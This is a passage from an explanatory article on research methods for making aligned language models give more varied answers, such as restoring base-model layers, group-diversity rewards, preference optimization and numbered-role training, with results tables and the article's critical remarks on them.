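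To choose the layers, they used prompts with a known set of valid answers, such as a request for a random integer from 0 to 5. For every run of consecutive layers, they measured how much probability went to valid answers and how evenly it was spread among them. They picked the run that gave the most even spread while putting at least 90% as much probability on valid answers as the aligned model did. The search took an hour or less on one GPU. It selected 6 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of Qwen2.5 7B and 11 of Gemma 2 9B, all from the middle or later part of the model.

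The main test used the 40 factual questions from the verbalized sampling study. When asked to name a US national park, the aligned Llama model kept answering Yellowstone. With its six layers restored, it named a different park in each of eight sample answers. The table shows the average share of correct answers that appeared at least once in 128 attempts. In the rows with verbalized sampling, the model wrote four answers per reply.

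| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 20% | 9% | 10% |
| With verbalized sampling | 37% | 25% | 19% |
| With restored layers | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| With both | 64% | 32% | 36% |

Verbalized sampling missed many answers that became available once the layers changed, so this kind of prompt does not reach every possible answer, at least in models of this size. A better prompt might reach more, since the test used only one version of the prompt and asked for only four answers at a time.

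The result shows that Llama can give far more varied answers while most of its layers stay as fine-tuning left them. It does not show whether the aligned model had lost the missing answers. Llama surely still has information about parks other than Yellowstone, and verbalized sampling brought some of them out, but the restored layers came from the base model, so the result does not prove that everything was still there. The choice of layers mattered. Restoring the same number at the start of the stack changed almost nothing, and restoring them at the end reduced the share of Qwen's answers that were correct from nearly 100% to 70%.

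Restoring the layers also made raising the temperature more useful. In the unmodified models, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased coverage less than verbalized sampling did. With the layers restored, a temperature of 1.5 brought coverage to 41% for Qwen and 51% for Gemma, well above what verbalized sampling achieved with the same layers. This fits Banayeeanzade and colleagues' explanation, because flattening a distribution helps more when valid answers already have a reasonable share of the probability.

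In creative writing, restoration raised the average embedding distance by 42.5% and lowered quality scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.1%. The 42.5% figure may contain an error, because the reported distances for Qwen's poems and stories are identical to three decimals under every method, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Without Qwen's stories, the average gain would be about 45%, so the finding that restoration increases diversity does not depend on them.

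More variety did not always mean more originality. When asked three times for a joke, the aligned Llama model produced the same one each time, about Pavlov, Schrödinger and a librarian. The restored model produced three different jokes, all of them old: the same librarian joke, one about a fake noodle called an "impasta", and one about atoms that make up everything.

Quality fell slightly on average, and it fell more for poems and stories than for jokes. With both restored layers and verbalized sampling, the share of correct answers to the factual questions was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with the aligned model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* did not test models above 9 billion parameters. Its method, like conformative decoding, works only where the base version is available.

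### Rewarding an answer or a group

Restoring layers undoes some of the effects of fine-tuning. Developers could instead change what fine-tuning rewards. One option is to add a bonus for originality to each answer's quality score. If $q(y)$ is the quality of answer $y$, $o(y)$ is its originality judged by itself, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, the aim is to maximise

$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}\big[q(y) + \lambda\, o(y)\big]$$

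The average of $q + \lambda o$ over a model's answers can't exceed the value of the best single answer, so the model can do no better than to repeat that answer. If that answer compares time to a thief, every user gets the same comparison. A larger $\lambda$ may favor a stranger metaphor, but using two metaphors never scores higher on average than repeating the best one.

Real preference training also penalises distance from a reference model, so it would narrow the distribution without reducing it to a single answer. The originality bonus would still not reward differences between answers.

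A reward for a group compares answers with each other. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two independent answers to the same request, and $d(y,y')$ the distance between them:

$$J_{\text{group}} = \mathbb{E}\big[q(y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(y, y')\big]$$

A model that always gives answer A gets nothing from the second term. Suppose it gives answer B instead in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The average quality falls by $\varepsilon(q_A - q_B)$. The average distance rises by about $2\varepsilon\, d(A,B)$, because either of the two answers could be the B. The change pays off if

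$$2\lambda\, d(A,B) > q_A - q_B$$

When A and B are equally good, any positive $\lambda$ makes repeating one answer suboptimal. When A is better, $\lambda$ has to be large enough to make up for the difference in quality. If the qualities are 1 and 0.9 and the distance between the answers is 1, the optimal split at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 75% A and 25% B. Below $\lambda = 0.05$, always answering A is still optimal.

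Too much weight causes the opposite problem. With a $\lambda$ of 10, an answer with a quality of 0 is worth giving if it is far enough from the others, as nonsense often is. A group reward therefore needs some protection against bad answers.

Averaging the distances also fails to rule out repetition, because a pool full of duplicates can still have a large mean distance. Rewarding each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour fixes this problem.

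### Training on rare answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) selects training pairs for variety as well as quality. It collects several answers to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer a good, rare answer over a poor, common one. An answer counts as rare only relative to the others collected, so if developers build the pairs only once, the model could start repeating an answer that used to be rare.

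*Forty Shades of Blue* used Diverse Preference Optimization as a baseline for its own training technique. On open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, the method raised the mean pairwise distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.132 to 0.274. Average accuracy on seven general tests of subjects such as mathematics and common sense also rose, from 62.9% to 66.2%. When the model reasoned before answering, distance rose less, from 0.136 to 0.200, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. These results come from a paper with a competing technique, and the method's inventors might have obtained better ones with different settings.

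Creative Preference Optimization (Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2025) also makes diversity an explicit goal of preference training. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way with their own method. They had each model write stories, then measured embedding distance and differences in plot. To compare plots, they used GPT-5 mini to treat each story as a network of characters and events and estimate how many changes would turn one network into another.

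| Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding distance | Plot difference | Relevance (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| Creative Preference Optimization | 0.350 | 0.514 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| CreativeInstruct without markers | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Creative Preference Optimization changed the plots much more than the embedding distance suggests. It also lowered relevance by almost a full point, so some of the plots may be new because they strayed from the request.

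### Learning when to write like a base model

CreativeInstruct trains an aligned model to imitate its base version in selected passages. Sahu and colleagues first had a base model and an aligned model write texts together. The base model usually supplied the next word where it was uncertain, while the aligned model handled punctuation and the more predictable words. They put special markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the aligned model on 12,000 of these texts. The finished model writes the markers itself and works without the base model.

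The markers added little to Llama's diversity, as the table shows, but they raised its writing quality. Most of the gain in diversity came from the training texts. Oddly, the two-model method that produced those texts scored 0.255 for embedding distance when it wrote the test stories, lower than the aligned model alone. The paper suggests that the trained model generalised beyond its examples, but it does not establish why.

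Relevance fell for Llama under this method too. A reward model trained on human judgements of writing scored the new stories higher, but GPT-5 mini rated them less faithful to the request, so whether quality held up depends on the measure used.

Three human annotators compared sets of five short stories from the original and the retrained Llama, using 50 prompts in all. They judged the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be due to chance. The annotators saw five stories side by side, so repetition could lower their creativity judgements, unlike in studies where raters see one answer at a time. The researchers dropped the human quality ratings because the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict.

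One prompt was for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday. Four of the original model's five stories opened with the narrator waking to "an eerie silence". One of the retrained model's stories opened the same way, but the others began with a walk down the street, a gathering crowd, an unusual feeling and an admission of confusion.

The method worked less well on the newest large model in the study, Qwen3 32B. Embedding distance rose from 0.253 to 0.301 and the plot score hardly changed. Writing quality fell from 7.39 to 6.32, the only decline on that score among the five models. No base version of Qwen3 32B is public, so the training texts came from the older Qwen2.5 32B. The decline may have been caused by those weaker texts rather than the model's size.

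### Numbered roles that compete

The training technique in *Forty Shades of Blue*, mode-conditioned reinforcement learning, uses a group reward directly. The system prompt tells the model "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, up to six. The numbers have no meaning at first. During training, the model answers each request once in every role, and an answer earns more when it differs from the other five:

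$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i \min_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is a quality reward and $d$ is half the cosine distance between two answers. The factor $g_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a quality threshold and 0 otherwise, so a bad answer gets no reward for being different. The threshold depends on how well the untrained model answered the same request. Further penalties discourage excessive length and language switching, which the model could otherwise use to make its answers look different.

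The researchers also removed parts of the reward to test the argument for group rewards. Training on quality alone produced less diverse answers than the untrained model gave with role numbers added to its prompt. Training on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. When they added the two rewards without a threshold, a low weight on diversity had little effect and a high weight reduced accuracy, as expected from the two-term objective.

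The next table compares results for Qwen3-8B. The quality scores apply to answers on NoveltyBench.

| Qwen3-8B | Distance, open-ended requests | Distance, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 0.274 | 0.380 | 4.87 |
| Numbered roles | 0.482 | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Original model, with reasoning | 0.136 | 0.258 | 4.90 |
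| Numbered roles, with reasoning | 0.909 | 0.800 | 3.39 |

Without reasoning, the numbered roles increased both diversity and quality. With reasoning, the distances became several times larger, but NoveltyBench quality fell by almost a third. A distance of 0.909 is suspiciously high. In Jiang and colleagues' study, answers to unrelated requests had a distance of 0.8 to 0.9, though with a different embedding model. Answers that all address the same request should be closer together than that.

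For the open-ended requests, the paper measures quality by accuracy on general tests, which shows that the model kept its other abilities but not that its varied answers were good. On a task that asked for future research papers based on earlier work, the numbered roles barely raised diversity when the model did not use reasoning, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, compared with 18 for the original. The result was less impressive when the request was for one well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different titles, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The reward had made the answers different but not independent of each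 other, and not all of these books are obvious choices for such a list.

If the system prompt leaves out the role, the model returns to ordinary single answers. This is useful for factual questions, but an application has to assign different roles to different requests.

These experiments used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The largest model used to test any of the four training methods had 32 billion, so the tests don't show how well the methods would work on the biggest current chatbots. Users of those chatbots can't test this themselves, because only the companies can change the weights.
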